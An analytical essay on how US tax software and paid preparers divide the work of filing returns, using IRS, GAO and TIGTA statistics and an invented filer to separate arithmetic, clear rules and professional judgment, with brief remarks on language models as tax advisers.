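# What consumer tax software shows about automating professional judgment

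## How tax returns are prepared and how software took over the work

Tax software asks a person questions about income and circumstances and fills in the tax return from the answers. Americans have used it at home since the 1980s. The *2026 Filing season statistics* (2026) from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, show 65.7 million electronic returns from people who prepared their own by May 8 of that year. Accountants and other paid advisers used to do much of this work and still do a good deal of it. Tax therefore offers about forty years of experience with software doing part of a professional's job, in tens of millions of cases a year, with a government agency counting the results. That experience is relevant now that people take tax, legal and medical questions to language models, AI systems that answer in ordinary language.

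### What a return is, and what the IRS already knows

A US income tax return is a form, usually with attachments, on which a person or married couple reports a year's income, claims deductions and credits, and calculates the tax. It is due on April 15 of the following year, though as many as 20 million people a year request an extension to October (Bramwell, 2026, *Key IRS Deadline Looms for as Many as 20 Million Tax Filers*). The IRS processes the returns, pays refunds and collects what people owe. It collected a record $5.6 trillion in fiscal 2026 (Broderick, 2026, *IRS reports record $5.6 trillion in tax collections, historic refunds*). That total includes payroll and business taxes.

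In Britain and some other countries, employers' deductions settle the tax of most employees, who never file a return. American employers also withhold tax from each paycheck, but the amount is an estimate, and the return settles the difference. For example, a single worker who earned $50,000 in wages in 2025 and had no other income could subtract the standard deduction, a flat amount available to anyone, of $15,750. That left $34,250 to tax. The first $11,925 was taxed at 10 percent and the rest at 12 percent, so the tax came to about $3,870. If the employer withheld $4,600, the IRS would refund about $730.

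Like this worker, about 65 percent of the 140 million people who had filed by April 17, 2026 were due a refund, according to Sahadi's *Americans’ taxes by the numbers*. The average refund was $3,276 in IRS figures through May 8. Over-withholding is part of the reason, but Congress also pays some benefits through the return as refundable credits, which can exceed the tax a person owes. Of the 116.9 million refunds that individuals received in fiscal 2025, 22.2 million included the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and 14.0 million included a refundable child tax credit, according to the IRS's *Returns filed, taxes collected and refunds issued*.

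The IRS can check wages and much investment income against information sent by employers, banks and others, which is called third-party reporting. Employers send a Form W-2 for each employee, showing pay and tax withheld, and banks, brokers and other payers send versions of Form 1099. The IRS's *Data Book, 2025* (2026) counts 4.47 billion such documents in one fiscal year, more than 27 for every individual return. Computers match them against the returns, and where the figures disagree, the agency opens a case, contacts the taxpayer and assesses tax on whatever remains unexplained. In fiscal 2025 the IRS closed 987,460 of these cases and added $5.9 billion in tax and interest, using staff time equal to 1,428 full-time jobs. The IRS's *Compliance presence* records about half as many closed audits, 497,621 across all kinds of return. When someone doesn't file a return, a second program can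 build one from the W-2s and 1099s and assess the tax on that.

The IRS can match a return only against what third parties have reported. No form reaches the IRS when a customer pays a handyman $200 in cash, and none shows how much of a car's mileage was for business or which parent a child lived with for most of the year. So a return mixes lines that the IRS could nearly fill in itself with lines that depend on the taxpayer's word.

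### Three ways to prepare a return

The oldest way to prepare a tax return is by hand. The taxpayer reads the instructions, copies figures from the W-2 and other documents onto the form, does the arithmetic and mails the return.

The second is to use tax software at home. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *Tax Administration* (2009) that three companies served most of the people who prepared and e-filed their own returns. Intuit's TurboTax alone accounted for more than half of those returns. The companies charged more for versions that handled things like business expenses than for versions that handled simple returns. A small minority of filers has used free software through two programs, Free File and Direct File.

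The third way is to hire a paid preparer, but preparers' training varies widely. Certified public accountants and attorneys hold professional licenses. Enrolled agents have passed an IRS tax examination or qualified through past work at the agency. Everyone else is "unenrolled", including self-employed preparers and the staff of storefront chains. Unenrolled preparers made up 55 percent of the total in March 2014, according to GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2014), and the IRS has little power over them. It began to set testing and education requirements in 2010, but the courts ruled that it lacked the authority, and as of February 2026 Congress had passed none of the bills that would grant it. In most states a person can charge for preparing tax returns without any credential, so a taxpayer who pays for help may not be consulting a professional.

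Guyton, Korobow and colleagues reported in *The Effects of Tax Software and Paid Preparers on Compliance Costs* that paid preparers were already doing 97 percent of their returns on a computer in 2003. The same firms often supply both sides of the market. Intuit sells TurboTax to households and Lacerte and ProSeries to professionals, and H&R Block, which ran some 13,000 offices at the time of GAO's 2009 report, also sold a home program. Comparing "software" with "a preparer" therefore means comparing two people who use software, the taxpayer and someone with more practice.

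### Inside the software

Consumer tax software collects facts through an interview, a sequence of questions that usually starts with the household (marriage, children, address), goes on to each kind of income and ends with deductions and credits. Each answer determines what comes next, so only users who report freelance work are asked about business expenses. Some questions also put the law into plain words. For example, "Did this child live with you for more than half the year?" covers part of a statutory definition that few users have read. Users don't need to know which form their answers end up on.

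The calculation engine applies fixed rules, so the same entries always give the same result. Programmers write those rules from the tax code and revise them every year. For the worker with $50,000 in wages, the engine subtracts the standard deduction, applies the two rates, compares the result with the tax withheld and writes each figure on the right line. It can also calculate the tax under other choices, such as listing deductions one by one, and show which gives the lower tax. When an entry changes, the engine updates every figure that depends on it.

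Suppose the same worker also cleared $3,000 from weekend repair jobs. When the worker enters that figure, the engine adds about $420 in self-employment tax and some more income tax, and most of the $730 refund disappears. If the worker thinks that cash jobs do not count and answers no to the question about other work, the engine correctly computes the tax on the wrong income. Reed, Wagner and colleagues point out in *Experts, Commercial Software, and the Internal Revenue Service* that the software does not generate a return without a human being involved, either the taxpayer or a preparer.

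A language model is an AI system trained on a very large body of text that answers in ordinary language and does not follow a fixed set of tax rules. Someone can describe a whole situation in a few untidy sentences (a move between states in June, a former spouse who also wants to claim the son, a sideline selling pottery), ask what it means for the return, and then ask why. A conventional interview cannot answer questions its designers did not plan for. But a language model has no rule base to inspect, the same facts worded differently may produce a different answer, and wrong answers read as smoothly as right ones. Developers can also combine a language model with a calculation engine, using the model for the conversation and the engine for the arithmetic. The arithmetic then follows fixed rules again, but the model may still turn the user's description into the wrong entries.

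### From pencil to program

The share of individual returns prepared on a computer, whether by preparers or households, rose from 13 percent in 1987 to over 85 percent in 2003, according to Guyton and colleagues, who drew on an IRS study of filers. They also report that between 1993 and 2003, the share of taxpayers who did their own returns without software fell from 41 to 13 percent, while the share who did their own on a computer rose from 8 to 25 percent and the share who paid someone rose from 51 to 62 percent.

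For 2007, GAO counted 39.5 million returns that individuals prepared with commercial software, 77.7 million that paid preparers completed with professional software, and 21.2 million that taxpayers or preparers filled in by hand. People printed and mailed 35.7 million of the computer-prepared returns, so the number filed electronically was far below the number prepared with software.

The gap has since nearly closed, which helps because the current IRS tables count returns by how they were filed and don't directly show how they were prepared. For 2025, the last full year, the IRS's *Filing season statistics for week ending Dec. 26, 2025* show 165.8 million returns. Tax professionals e-filed 87.9 million of them and self-preparers 67.1 million. The remaining 10.9 million or so are a rough upper limit on the number prepared by hand, since some people still print a return from software and mail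 it.

| Year | By hand | Own return, with software | Paid preparer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 41% | 8% | 51% | Guyton and colleagues |
| 2003 | 13% | 25% | 62% | Guyton and colleagues |
| 2007 | 15% (includes some preparers' returns) | 28% | 56% | GAO |
| 2025 | at most about 7% (all paper returns) | 40% (e-filed) | 53% (e-filed) | IRS |

The rows come from different counts with slightly different categories, so a change of a few points between them means little. The apparent fall in paid preparation between 2003 and 2007 may be partly due to the change of source.

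The 2026 season looks much the same so far. By May 8 the IRS had received 145.0 million returns, 141.0 million of them electronically. Professionals e-filed 75.3 million of these, or 53 percent, and self-preparers e-filed 65.7 million. The professionals' final share will almost certainly be higher, because people who file late mostly use preparers. Between early May and late December 2025, professionals e-filed 13.0 million returns and self-preparers only 2.5 million.

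### Why half still pay

Almost no one fills in a return by hand anymore, yet about half of filers still pay a person to prepare theirs, roughly the same share as in 1993. On these figures, software replaced paper and pencil but not paid preparers, even though it was cheap, widely sold and able to do the arithmetic.

One explanation is time. Guyton and colleagues estimated how much time and money taxpayers spent using each method in 2000. Software users spent an average of 37 hours on their taxes, compared with 28 for people who paid a preparer and 18 for people who worked by hand. But people with complicated taxes are less likely to work by hand, so at least part of this gap is a selection effect, which reflects who chose each method rather than the method itself. To correct for this, the researchers modeled which taxpayers choose which method, used that model to adjust their estimates of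 time and money, and then simulated each group using the methods it had not chosen.

After the correction, software users saved 7.5 hours and spent an extra $11 compared with preparing their returns by hand. People who paid a preparer would have spent about 23 more hours a year doing their own returns, with almost no difference between working by hand and using software. Software would have saved them $212 in fees and expenses, so paying a preparer was worthwhile for anyone who valued an hour at more than about $9.

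The result depends heavily on the correction. Without it, the same customers appeared to save only about an hour compared with working by hand. The surveys also date from 1999 and 2000, when many households had no computer, and the researchers called their findings preliminary. Still, better software might not have changed the result much, because software users spent only about 7 of their 37 hours completing forms and about 20 keeping records, and a program that fills in forms leaves most of that work to the user.

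Trust may also keep people paying for tax preparation. Reed and colleagues had 146 taxpayers prepare their taxes three times: with a tax professional, with commercial software and with IRS software. Participants rated the professional highest and the IRS program lowest. Their trust in the method predicted how they chose to file, but their trust in the result did not. Participants were 28 on average, and Reed and colleagues present the findings as evidence about lower-income filers, so the experiment is weak evidence about, for example, retired couples with rental property. It also suggests that people may settle for a cheaper method when the one they trust costs more.

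## Which part of the work is judgment

People who hire a preparer may be paying for professional judgment, as well as for saved time and help they trust. Judgment means deciding which facts matter, how a rule applies to them and how much risk to accept, where no fixed procedure settles the answer. Much of the work on a return doesn't require it, such as arithmetic and applying clear rules like the one that a child must be under 17 at the end of the year for the child tax credit. A beginner would get a clear rule wrong only by not knowing it.

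Two questions help to tell judgment from the rest of the work. Could someone write down, before meeting the taxpayer, steps that always lead to the answer? Would two competent preparers with the same facts have to agree? For arithmetic and clear rules, the answer to both is yes. Sometimes the answers differ. When experienced preparers all sense that a customer's account of his cash takings doesn't add up, but none of them could turn that sense into steps, they are using judgment even though they agree.

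Labor economists draw a similar line between routine tasks, which follow steps a programmer can spell out, and non-routine tasks, which don't. They use it to predict which work computers will take over. The distinction applies to tasks rather than whole jobs. A single tax return includes both kinds, although so much of tax work already consists of steps that it looks easy to automate.

### Eight decisions on one return

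Nina, an invented filer, is an unmarried mother who pays all her own rent. In 2025 she earned $32,000 in wages and $9,000 from delivering parcels through an app, with no tips. She drove 5,000 miles between pickups and drop-offs, and another 1,500 between her home and the first or last stop of the day. On some evenings she sorts parcels and keeps her records in a 120-square-foot room that she uses for nothing else, although her son's old toys fill its closet. Her son, who is nine, spent 175 nights with her, 176 with his father and 14 at a summer camp, and the parents have no written schedule. Nina can also sign on her mother's savings account in Portugal.

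Suppose first that she counts her son and leaves out the room and the drives from home. The IRS allows 70 cents a mile for 2025, so her delivery miles reduce the $9,000 to a profit of $5,500. Self-employment tax is 15.3 percent of 92.35 percent of that profit, or $777. Subtracting half of that tax from her income leaves $37,111. As a head of household (an unmarried person who keeps up a home for a child, for example), she subtracts a standard deduction of $23,625, and a separate deduction for small businesses takes off about $1,022 more. She pays 10 percent on the remaining $12,464, or $1,246.

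The two taxes come to $2,023. She subtracts a child tax credit of $2,200 and an earned income tax credit of $2,129. The earned income credit peaks at $4,328 for a parent with one child and falls by about 16 cents for each dollar of income above $23,350. So the government owes her about $2,300, plus whatever her employer withheld.

The table shows how far that result moves with each decision.

| Decision | Kind | What turns on it |
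|---|---|---|
| Multiply 5,000 miles by 70 cents | Arithmetic | $160 more tax if she writes $3,050 instead of $3,500 |
| Subtract the deductions from income | Arithmetic | $100 more if the result is $1,000 too high |
| Count the delivery money as income, whether or not a form arrives | Clear rule | $2,000 less if she wrongly leaves it out |
| Take the standard deduction or list $4,000 of state tax and gifts | Clear rule | $2,300 more if she lists them |
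| Report that she can sign on a foreign account | Clear rule | No tax, but possible penalties if it held over $10,000 |
| Decide where her son lived | Judgment | $5,300 more if he doesn't count |
| Decide whether the room is a home office | Judgment | $220 less if it is |
| Decide whether the drives from home are business miles | Judgment | $380 less if they are, which depends on the room |

Several of these amounts arise because each dollar of delivery profit costs Nina about 36 cents: 14 cents in self-employment tax, 7 cents in income tax and 15 cents in lost earned income credit. An arithmetic error can be any size, and the numbers would differ for another family. But on this return, not knowing a clear rule costs more than misjudging both the room and the drives.

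If the son doesn't count as Nina's qualifying child, she loses all of her child tax credit and earned income credit, and she pays about $960 more in income tax as a single filer. He must have lived with her for more than half the year, and 175 nights is not enough. But the IRS gives a night at camp to the parent with whom the child would otherwise have slept, so Nina needs at least eight of the camp nights to qualify.

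A careful preparer would ask where the boy spent the previous August, what the parents wrote to each other before camp, and whether the father means to claim him too. The preparer would then have to advise Nina whether that evidence would hold up if the IRS wrote to her. Anyone can look up the rule, but it depends on what would have happened if the boy had not gone to camp.

Deciding whether the room qualifies also takes judgment, because the law requires regular and exclusive business use but doesn't say how many evenings count as regular. If the room qualifies as the main place where Nina runs her delivery work, her drives from home count as business trips instead of commuting. A filer who considers the room and the drives separately could easily miss the larger saving.

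### Where software sends each decision

The calculation engine does the arithmetic and compares the two deductions, and no judgment goes into either task. If Nina were careless, the comparison could save her $2,300 without her having to understand either deduction. That is a large benefit to someone who can't afford advice.

When a legal term is ambiguous, programmers commonly leave it as an input, as Lawsky (2024) describes in *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations*. The form has a line for the gain on a capital asset, and the taxpayer works out from the instructions what a capital asset is. Tax software has the same blanks. In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had language models write tax programs from IRS forms. They counted 1,847 boxes on 26 forms and found that 1,021 of them, or 55 percent, were raw inputs. Many of those inputs are facts that anyone can copy from a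 document, such as the wages on a W-2. Others are conclusions the taxpayer has to reach, but a program takes both in the same way, as a number or a yes.

So the software asks Nina to make the judgments herself. A program might ask whether she used the room regularly and exclusively for business. She doesn't think of the toys, or of how many evenings count as regular, so she clicks yes. *Exceptional Cases* (Cauble, 2025) describes the same problem in an IRS tool that asks people paying for a course whether their trade or business was "already established" when they began the course. The words sound ordinary, and most users have no reason to suspect that courts have argued over them.

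The wording of a question can also settle the matter before the user thinks about it. If the software asks how many nights the boy slept at Nina's home, she answers 175, which rules out the credits. If it asks how long he lived with her and notes that camp can count, she may still qualify. Similarly, a user asked for "miles driven for deliveries" will leave out the drives from home, while one asked for "miles driven for work" will probably include them.

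Cauble tested this on people who were not tax experts. They considered a man with breathing difficulties who leaves his city on his doctor's advice because of wildfire smoke, sees no doctor while away, and wants to deduct the cost of the trip. Of the 176 people who read the relevant passage of an IRS publication, 77 percent concluded that he could not deduct it, compared with 53 percent of the 174 who answered the questions in the IRS's online tool. The law on such a trip is somewhat uncertain, so neither answer is clearly correct.

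The branching of the questions probably explains much of the gap. One sentence in the publication rules out trips for general health even when a doctor recommends them. In the tool, only users who have already said the trip was mainly for medical care see a question with that wording. Cauble tried four situations, and in each the two groups formed significantly different impressions. The tool was not always the worse guide, because in some cases it left out irrelevant detail that misled people who read it in the publication.

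Software can also fill in an answer by default. GAO reported in 2009 that some companies' software had preset the question about foreign bank accounts to "no", and that the IRS was working with the companies to make users choose. Nina would have had to notice the question and change the answer, without being prompted to remember her mother's account. The preset did not replace her judgment, though, because nothing about the account is a matter of opinion.

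GAO's other example is the software paid preparers use. The IRS office in charge of the earned income credit had worked with developers to remove preset answers to questions that were critical to getting the credit right. The developers also added a place for preparers to record any further questions they asked and the replies. A preparer who accepts a preset answer about where a child lived has exercised no judgment, so hiring a professional did not guarantee that anyone had asked the taxpayer. GAO added that these fixes were ad hoc, because the IRS tested whether programs calculated correctly but not whether their guidance was good enough.

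### Clear answers to unclear law

The IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant works much like the interview in tax software, though it doesn't fill in a return. The user picks a topic, answers a few fixed questions and receives an answer such as "not a deductible expense". It had 55 topics in January 2021 and received more than five million visits in 2020. Blank and Osofsky (2023), in *Automated Agencies*, tested it on cases where the law is unsettled or depends on individual facts, and found that its answers were just as definite as in other cases.

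One of their cases is a car salesman who wants an MBA to become a manager. The tool asks whether he needs the degree to meet the minimum requirements of his job, he answers no, and after a few more questions it tells him that the cost is deductible. The IRS has won some court cases over MBA tuition and lost others. But Cauble points out that employees can't deduct such costs at all under the 2017 tax law, and that in a later version of the same example the tool's answer included this only at the end, after the part that sounded like a yes.

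In another case, the result goes against the taxpayer. A student's swimming scholarship requires her to stay eligible for meets and perhaps to help with fundraising. Her parents answer "All" to a question about how much of the scholarship was payment for services she had to perform, and the software tells them it is taxable. But a 1977 IRS ruling treats an athletic scholarship as tax-free if the college would not cancel it when the student couldn't take part, for example because of injury, and the software includes no question about this.

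Blank and Osofsky call this "simplexity": the government presents the law as simple without changing it or pointing out what it has left out. Their examples show that this happens but not how often, and they grant that the tool is often right on simple matters such as filing deadlines. The IRS first built the tool in 2008 for its own telephone staff, who had been giving callers inconsistent and even conflicting answers from printed publications. The agency found that the tool made their answers more consistent, more accurate and faster. A fixed set of questions also treats everyone alike, which an overworked human adviser may not do.

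One reply to Blank and Osofsky is that most filers never face an unclear question, and some evidence supports this. In *Automatic Tax Filing*, Goodman, Lim and colleagues (2022) simulated the government filling in everyone's 2019 return from the information it already held and the previous year's return. Between 66 and 75 million returns, 42 to 48 percent of the total, would have been accurate. A return that a computer can complete from the W-2s doesn't require an adviser's judgment. Nearly 90 percent of filers took the standard deduction that year, according to The Trusted Professional, a New York accountants' publication, which spared them most questions like those about the MBA and the medical trip.

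That supports the reply for a little under half of filers. Among the rest, many returns would fail the simulation for simple reasons, such as a charitable gift that no third party reports, so the share of filers who face an unclear question must be smaller than the share whose returns failed. The simulation also compared its results with the returns people had filed, and a match does not prove that both were right. Its success rate was lower for people with more dependents and for those with self-employment income, and Nina's situation, with one child and a sideline, is not unusual.

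Cauble objects to the reply because the error falls on people without good advice, who can't recognize that their case is unusual and ignore an answer that doesn't fit it. However, professional advice may start from the same simplified text. When Cauble asked 143 paid preparers what sources they would consult on a client's question, 59 percent mentioned informal IRS guidance or the IRS website without prompting. Later in the survey, 82 percent said they typically use IRS publications and also look elsewhere, and only 4 percent said they rely on the publications alone. On this evidence, customers pay mostly for the preparer to check other sources.

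The customer also pays for someone who will listen to facts that nobody asked about. Cauble compares the IRS tool with a letter ruling, a formal and fairly expensive procedure in which a taxpayer must disclose every relevant fact about a transaction and the IRS says how it will treat the transaction. Taxpayers using the online tool can disclose facts only by choosing from the menu.

Language models remove that limit, because Nina could mention the camp without waiting for a question about it. They can also answer a far wider range of questions. In *The Brave New World of Automated Agency Guidance*, Zelenak asked the IRS tool in April 2025 when a business must send a 1099 for freelance work, and it returned five results on other subjects. The free version of ChatGPT gave the correct threshold of $600. But that threshold is a clear rule, so the correct answer is not evidence of how well ChatGPT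 handles questions like the one about the camp.

The IRS tool, like other government tools, returns prewritten text, which users may still take for personal advice. Lawsky, in *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect*, describes this text as chopped-up official publications. She recalls ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that turned people's remarks back into questions. People who knew it was a machine soon insisted that it understood them. A more conversational tax tool could make it easier to mistake its answers for personal advice, and people who make that mistake have no reason to look for an adviser.

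### Judgment inside the forms

Lawsky argues in *Form as Formalization* that programmers at companies like Intuit mostly encode the tax forms rather than interpret the tax code themselves. The IRS has already turned much of the law into steps by writing those forms, and the way one line feeds into another can contain a judgment about what the law means. On this view, the software automated some judgment, but the IRS had already exercised it once for everyone.

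*Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations* separates two sorts of ambiguity. Congress leaves some terms open on purpose, such as "income" and "gift", and code can leave these as blanks for the user to fill in. Other ambiguities are accidental. For example, a statute may not make clear which of two calculations comes first, and nobody can compute the tax without choosing an order. The Treasury and the IRS often make that choice, sometimes openly and sometimes only through the layout of a form, in which case a taxpayer reading the form can't tell that a choice was made.

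Lawsky's clearest example is a mistake Congress made in 2017, when it created a new credit in the section on the child tax credit. In some circumstances, the credit depended on a person's earning less than the "exemption amount", a figure defined elsewhere in the code. The same law set that figure to $0 for the same years, so under a literal reading nobody could claim the credit in those circumstances. The IRS fixed this by departing from the words of the statute to follow what it took Congress to have meant. That decision required judgment, but programs that adopted the IRS's fix now apply it without repeating that judgment.

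Lawsky wants programmers to work from the statute itself, link each piece of code to the provision it carries out, and note wherever someone had to resolve an ambiguity. A program could then tell a taxpayer that one of those choices had affected the bill. Direct File, the IRS's own filing program, partly met these aims because the government published nearly all of its code. *Lawsky publishes article on Direct File*, from the University of Illinois College of Law, reports her finding that the code makes the program's legal and administrative choices easier to see, even for people who don't read code comfortably. According to Han and colleagues, who cite a Treasury audit, the program cost $16 million and took more than two years to build. It is unclear how much of that went toward interpreting the law, since a filing system also needs security, identity checks and a usable design.

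Commercial programs have no such public record. Lawsky recounts Zelenak's argument that easy software helped make the tax law more complex and turned it into a black box for the average taxpayer. Anyone can follow the steps on a tax form, and software still produces a completed one, but few people will go through it line by line when they have just seen their refund.

The engine would instantly determine Nina's deduction and credits, and she would answer the $5,300 question with one click. If most people in her position answer correctly, losing the questions a preparer would ask matters little. If they don't, their returns should still contain mistakes even when the arithmetic is perfect. It remains open whether the software automated the judgment, moved it to the user, or hid it.

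## Which errors fell and which did not

Some mistakes on a return are easy for the IRS to see. If Nina subtracts her deductions incorrectly, anyone with the return and a calculator can find the mistake. If she claims her son when he lived mostly with his father, the arithmetic is correct and every box is filled in, but the government pays her about $5,300 too much.

Processing errors are mistakes that show on the face of the return or when it enters the tax agency's systems. They include a wrong total, a missing form, and a Social Security number that doesn't match the name next to it. Wrongly claiming a son is a substantive error. A return with a substantive error states the wrong tax because it misreports income, a deduction or a credit, even if the arithmetic is right.

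Tax companies and the IRS have often said that software and electronic filing make returns more accurate. The evidence supports this for processing errors, although the best-known figures overstate software's own contribution. The claim is unproven for substantive errors, and more than half of returns were still wrong at a time when computers prepared most of them.

### Twenty percent against one percent

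The best-known error rates come from an IRS history of electronic filing (2011), which gives 20 percent for paper returns and 1 percent for e-filed ones but cites no source. TurboTax repeated the figures on its blog as a comparison of preparation methods, saying that 20 percent of returns done "with paper and pencil" had mistakes, against 1 percent of those prepared electronically. But the IRS was comparing filing methods, and many returns filed on paper had been prepared on a computer.

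The figures go back at least to the late 1990s. The 20 percent figure was then the error rate for paper returns processed by the IRS, whose staff typed about 40 percent of the data on each return into a computer and corrected whatever didn't fit. The IRS itself caused about half of the errors. Electronic returns skipped the typing, and fewer than 1 percent had errors.

About 100 million individual returns a year reached the IRS on paper, and about 70 million of them were printed from tax software, mostly in preparers' offices. If the IRS caused half of the 20 percent error rate on paper returns, taxpayers and preparers made mistakes on roughly 10 million of them. If all of those were among the 30 million handwritten returns, a third of handwritten returns had mistakes and none of the software-printed ones did. If the mistakes were spread evenly, software-printed returns had mistakes as often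 as handwritten ones. The first case is probably closer to the truth, because software doesn't make arithmetic mistakes, but comparing paper with electronic returns can't settle the question.

An older version of the comparison has the same problem. GAO's *Opportunities to Increase the Use of Electronic Filing* (1993) reports error rates of 2.8 percent for electronic returns and 18 percent for paper returns in the 1992 season. GAO gave two main reasons for the difference: computer checks caught errors before the return was filed, and nobody at the IRS had to process it by hand. Only the checks concerned the taxpayer's side of the work. Electronic filers were also an unusual group. They had to use a preparer or a transmitting firm, many wanted a quick refund, and the IRS could not yet accept every form electronically, which kept some more complicated returns on paper.

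Around 2006 the IRS made a more careful comparison in its publicity, claiming that people who e-filed had 99 percent accuracy, better than people who prepared their returns on a computer and then printed and mailed them. Both groups used software, so software can't explain the difference. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, reviewed the 66.4 million paper returns of 2008 and attributed their considerably higher error rates to mistakes IRS employees made in transcribing them.

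### What the inspector general counted

More recent figures look much worse. In the 2019 season the IRS received 155.8 million individual returns and sent 13.9 million of them, or 9 percent, to staff for manual review, according to TIGTA's *Expansion of Self-Correction for Electronic Filers* (2020). TIGTA's 2022 audit, *A Service-Wide Strategy Is Needed*, puts the 2020 error rate at 43.6 percent for paper returns and 4.51 percent for e-filed ones.

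In 2019, 13.9 million returns, or 9 percent, went to manual review. That included 6.4 million of the 138 million e-filed returns (4.6 percent) and 7.5 million of the 17.6 million paper returns (about 43 percent). The overall rate was low only because so few people still filed on paper.

| Season | E-filed | Paper | All returns | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 2.8% | 18% | about 16% | GAO |
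| 2019 | 4.6% | 43% | 9% | TIGTA |
| 2020 | 4.5% | 43.6% | about 7% | TIGTA |

The 1992 and 2020 totals weight each rate by the number of returns, and the 2019 rates come from TIGTA's counts. The fall from about 16 percent to 9 or 7 percent is the best evidence here that processing errors declined, but it is only rough evidence because GAO and TIGTA may not have counted the same things.

Both separate rates rose over the same period, which is odd if returns were improving. One reason is that the IRS manually reviews some returns that have nothing wrong. TIGTA found that in early 2020 the IRS stopped 405,301 e-filed returns because the filer's surname didn't match the first one on file. In 99 percent of those cases, the surname matched another name the IRS had for the same person. The IRS also stopped every return with an amount on one line for less common credits, so an examiner could type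 in figures that were nearly always in the electronic file already.

The e-filed rate also leaves out mistakes. Before the IRS accepts an e-filed return, its computers check it for more than 1,000 possible errors and send back any return that fails. Someone who enters a child's Social Security number wrongly, gets the return back and corrects it counts as having filed without error. Catching the mistake early helps the taxpayer, who would otherwise wait weeks for a letter, but much of that benefit comes from the IRS's checks rather than the program on the taxpayer's computer.

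The people who file on paper have also changed. About 90 percent of returns were filed on paper in 1992, and under 7 percent in 2020. Some of the remaining paper returns began as electronic ones, because a taxpayer who can't fix a rejected return has to mail it. The error rate on paper returns could therefore have risen without any filer becoming more careless.

TIGTA's 2022 audit blamed typing errors by IRS employees for the higher error rate on paper returns, but it isn't clear how much of the gap they explain. In 2019, examiners dealt with 17.1 million separate error conditions on paper returns, and 15.4 million of them were math errors or inconsistencies between forms. That category includes both taxpayers' arithmetic mistakes and digits mistyped by IRS employees.

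Manual correction also introduces errors. Examiners correcting returns could overwrite the child tax credit a family had claimed, and no computer checked whether the new amount was within the legal limit. TIGTA recalculated these credits for 2019 and found that they were a total of $8 million too high on 8,397 returns and $9.1 million too low on 12,147, with some families losing nearly $8,000.

Returns prepared with software still contain processing errors. More than a million e-filed returns in early 2020 lacked a required form about health insurance subsidies, and about half of them came from customers of a single software company. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2023), an office within the IRS that represents taxpayers, counted some 17 million "math error" notices in 2022, letters in which the IRS changes a return without an audit. That number was probably unusually high because many people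 that year had to report pandemic payments they had already received, and software calculates the wrong refund when a user misremembers the amount.

### More than half of returns were wrong

A return that passes all these checks may still state the wrong tax. To estimate how often that happens, the IRS audits a sample of returns under its National Research Program. Ordinary audits can't provide this estimate because the IRS usually selects returns that look suspicious.

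GAO analyzed this random audit data for tax years 2006 through 2009 and estimated that 55 percent of individual returns had an error that changed the tax due or the refund. The rate was 60 percent for returns by paid preparers and 50 percent for returns that taxpayers prepared themselves. Small errors count the same as large ones in these rates. The median extra tax owed was $354 for customers of paid preparers and $169 for self-preparers.

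GAO's estimates don't separate people who used software from people who worked by hand, so they can't test the claim directly. But GAO also counted how people prepared their returns in 2007, and about 15 percent were done by hand. Even if every one of those returns was wrong, they would account for only 15 of the 55 percentage points. The other 40 would have to come from the 85 percent of returns prepared by computer, so at least 47 percent of those would still have been wrong. The audit estimates could be off by several points, or as many as 10, but it is hard to get the share near the 1 percent in the publicity.

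This doesn't show that software failed to help. When most people prepared their returns by hand, the share with errors could have been 70 percent or 55 percent. We can't identify a trend without an error rate from audits in that period, measured in the same way.

The lines where the mistakes occurred show more about which errors software can prevent. For each of several lines, GAO estimated how often auditors found an error on that line, counting only the returns that included it.

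| Line on the return | Self-prepared | Paid preparer |
|---|---|---|
| Business income | 73% | 77% |
| Social Security and Medicare tax on unreported tips | 51% | 52% |
| Earned income tax credit | 44% | 51% |
| Education credit | 43% | 45% |
| Total income | 36% | 44% |
| Student loan interest | 30% | 34% |
| Itemized or standard deduction | 28% | 38% |

Business income and tips rank highest for errors, and they are largely amounts that only the taxpayer knows. The earned income credit depends on facts such as where a child slept. Software calculates this credit exactly, yet close to half of the claims were wrong. GAO cites IRS estimates that between $13.3 billion and $15.6 billion of the about $60 billion paid in fiscal 2013, or roughly a quarter, was improper.

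### Why the better method can look worse

In the raw figures, returns done by paid preparers were more likely to contain errors than returns people did themselves. GAO warned against concluding that using a preparer causes errors, because people with complicated returns use preparers more often and preparers depend on what their customers tell them. The difference may be another selection effect.

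An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose preparers make mistakes on 25 percent of simple returns and 65 percent of complex ones, and people who do their own make them on 30 and 70 percent. Preparers do better on both kinds, but three-quarters of their customers have complex returns, compared with one-quarter of self-preparers.

| | Simple returns | Complex returns | Share that are complex | All returns |
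|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid preparers | 25% wrong | 65% wrong | 75% | 55% wrong |
| Self-preparers | 30% wrong | 70% wrong | 25% | 40% wrong |

In this example, preparers have error rates of 25% on simple returns and 65% on complex ones, and three-quarters of their returns are complex, so their overall rate is 55%. Self-preparers have higher rates, 30% and 70%, but only a quarter of their returns are complex, so their overall rate is 40%. Preparers therefore look worse by 15 points despite doing better on both kinds of return. If both groups had an even mix of simple and complex returns, the overall rates would be 45% for preparers and 50% for self-preparers.

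The real mix was less lopsided than this, at least on the measures GAO published. For tax year 2011, preparers handled 63 percent of returns that itemized deductions and 53 percent of those that took the standard deduction, so itemizers made up about 34 percent of preparers' customers and 25 percent of self-preparers. Even if itemized returns had an error rate 40 points higher, as the complex returns do in the example, this difference would explain only about 3 points of the 10-point gap. But itemizing is a crude measure of complexity. Someone with a small business and a child who divides the year between two homes may well take the standard deduction, as Nina does.

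Comparing the same line on both kinds of return removes some of the difference in mix. The gap then narrows to 4 points for business income and nearly disappears for education credits, but it is still 7 points for the earned income credit and 10 for deductions. Preparers' customers with the same line may still have had harder cases or differed in honesty. Jones's Census Bureau study of credit overpayments cites earlier work suggesting that some people who intend to cheat go to a preparer because they expect less scrutiny. An auditor would then find more errors on preparers' returns even if every preparer were competent.

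The same sorting appears in costs. In the simulation by Guyton and colleagues, people had on average picked the method that was cheapest for them, counting their time, and correcting for this changed the results a great deal. Nobody has made a similar correction to the 60 and 50 percent figures, so they can't be used to rank preparers against software or to measure how software affected the people who used it.

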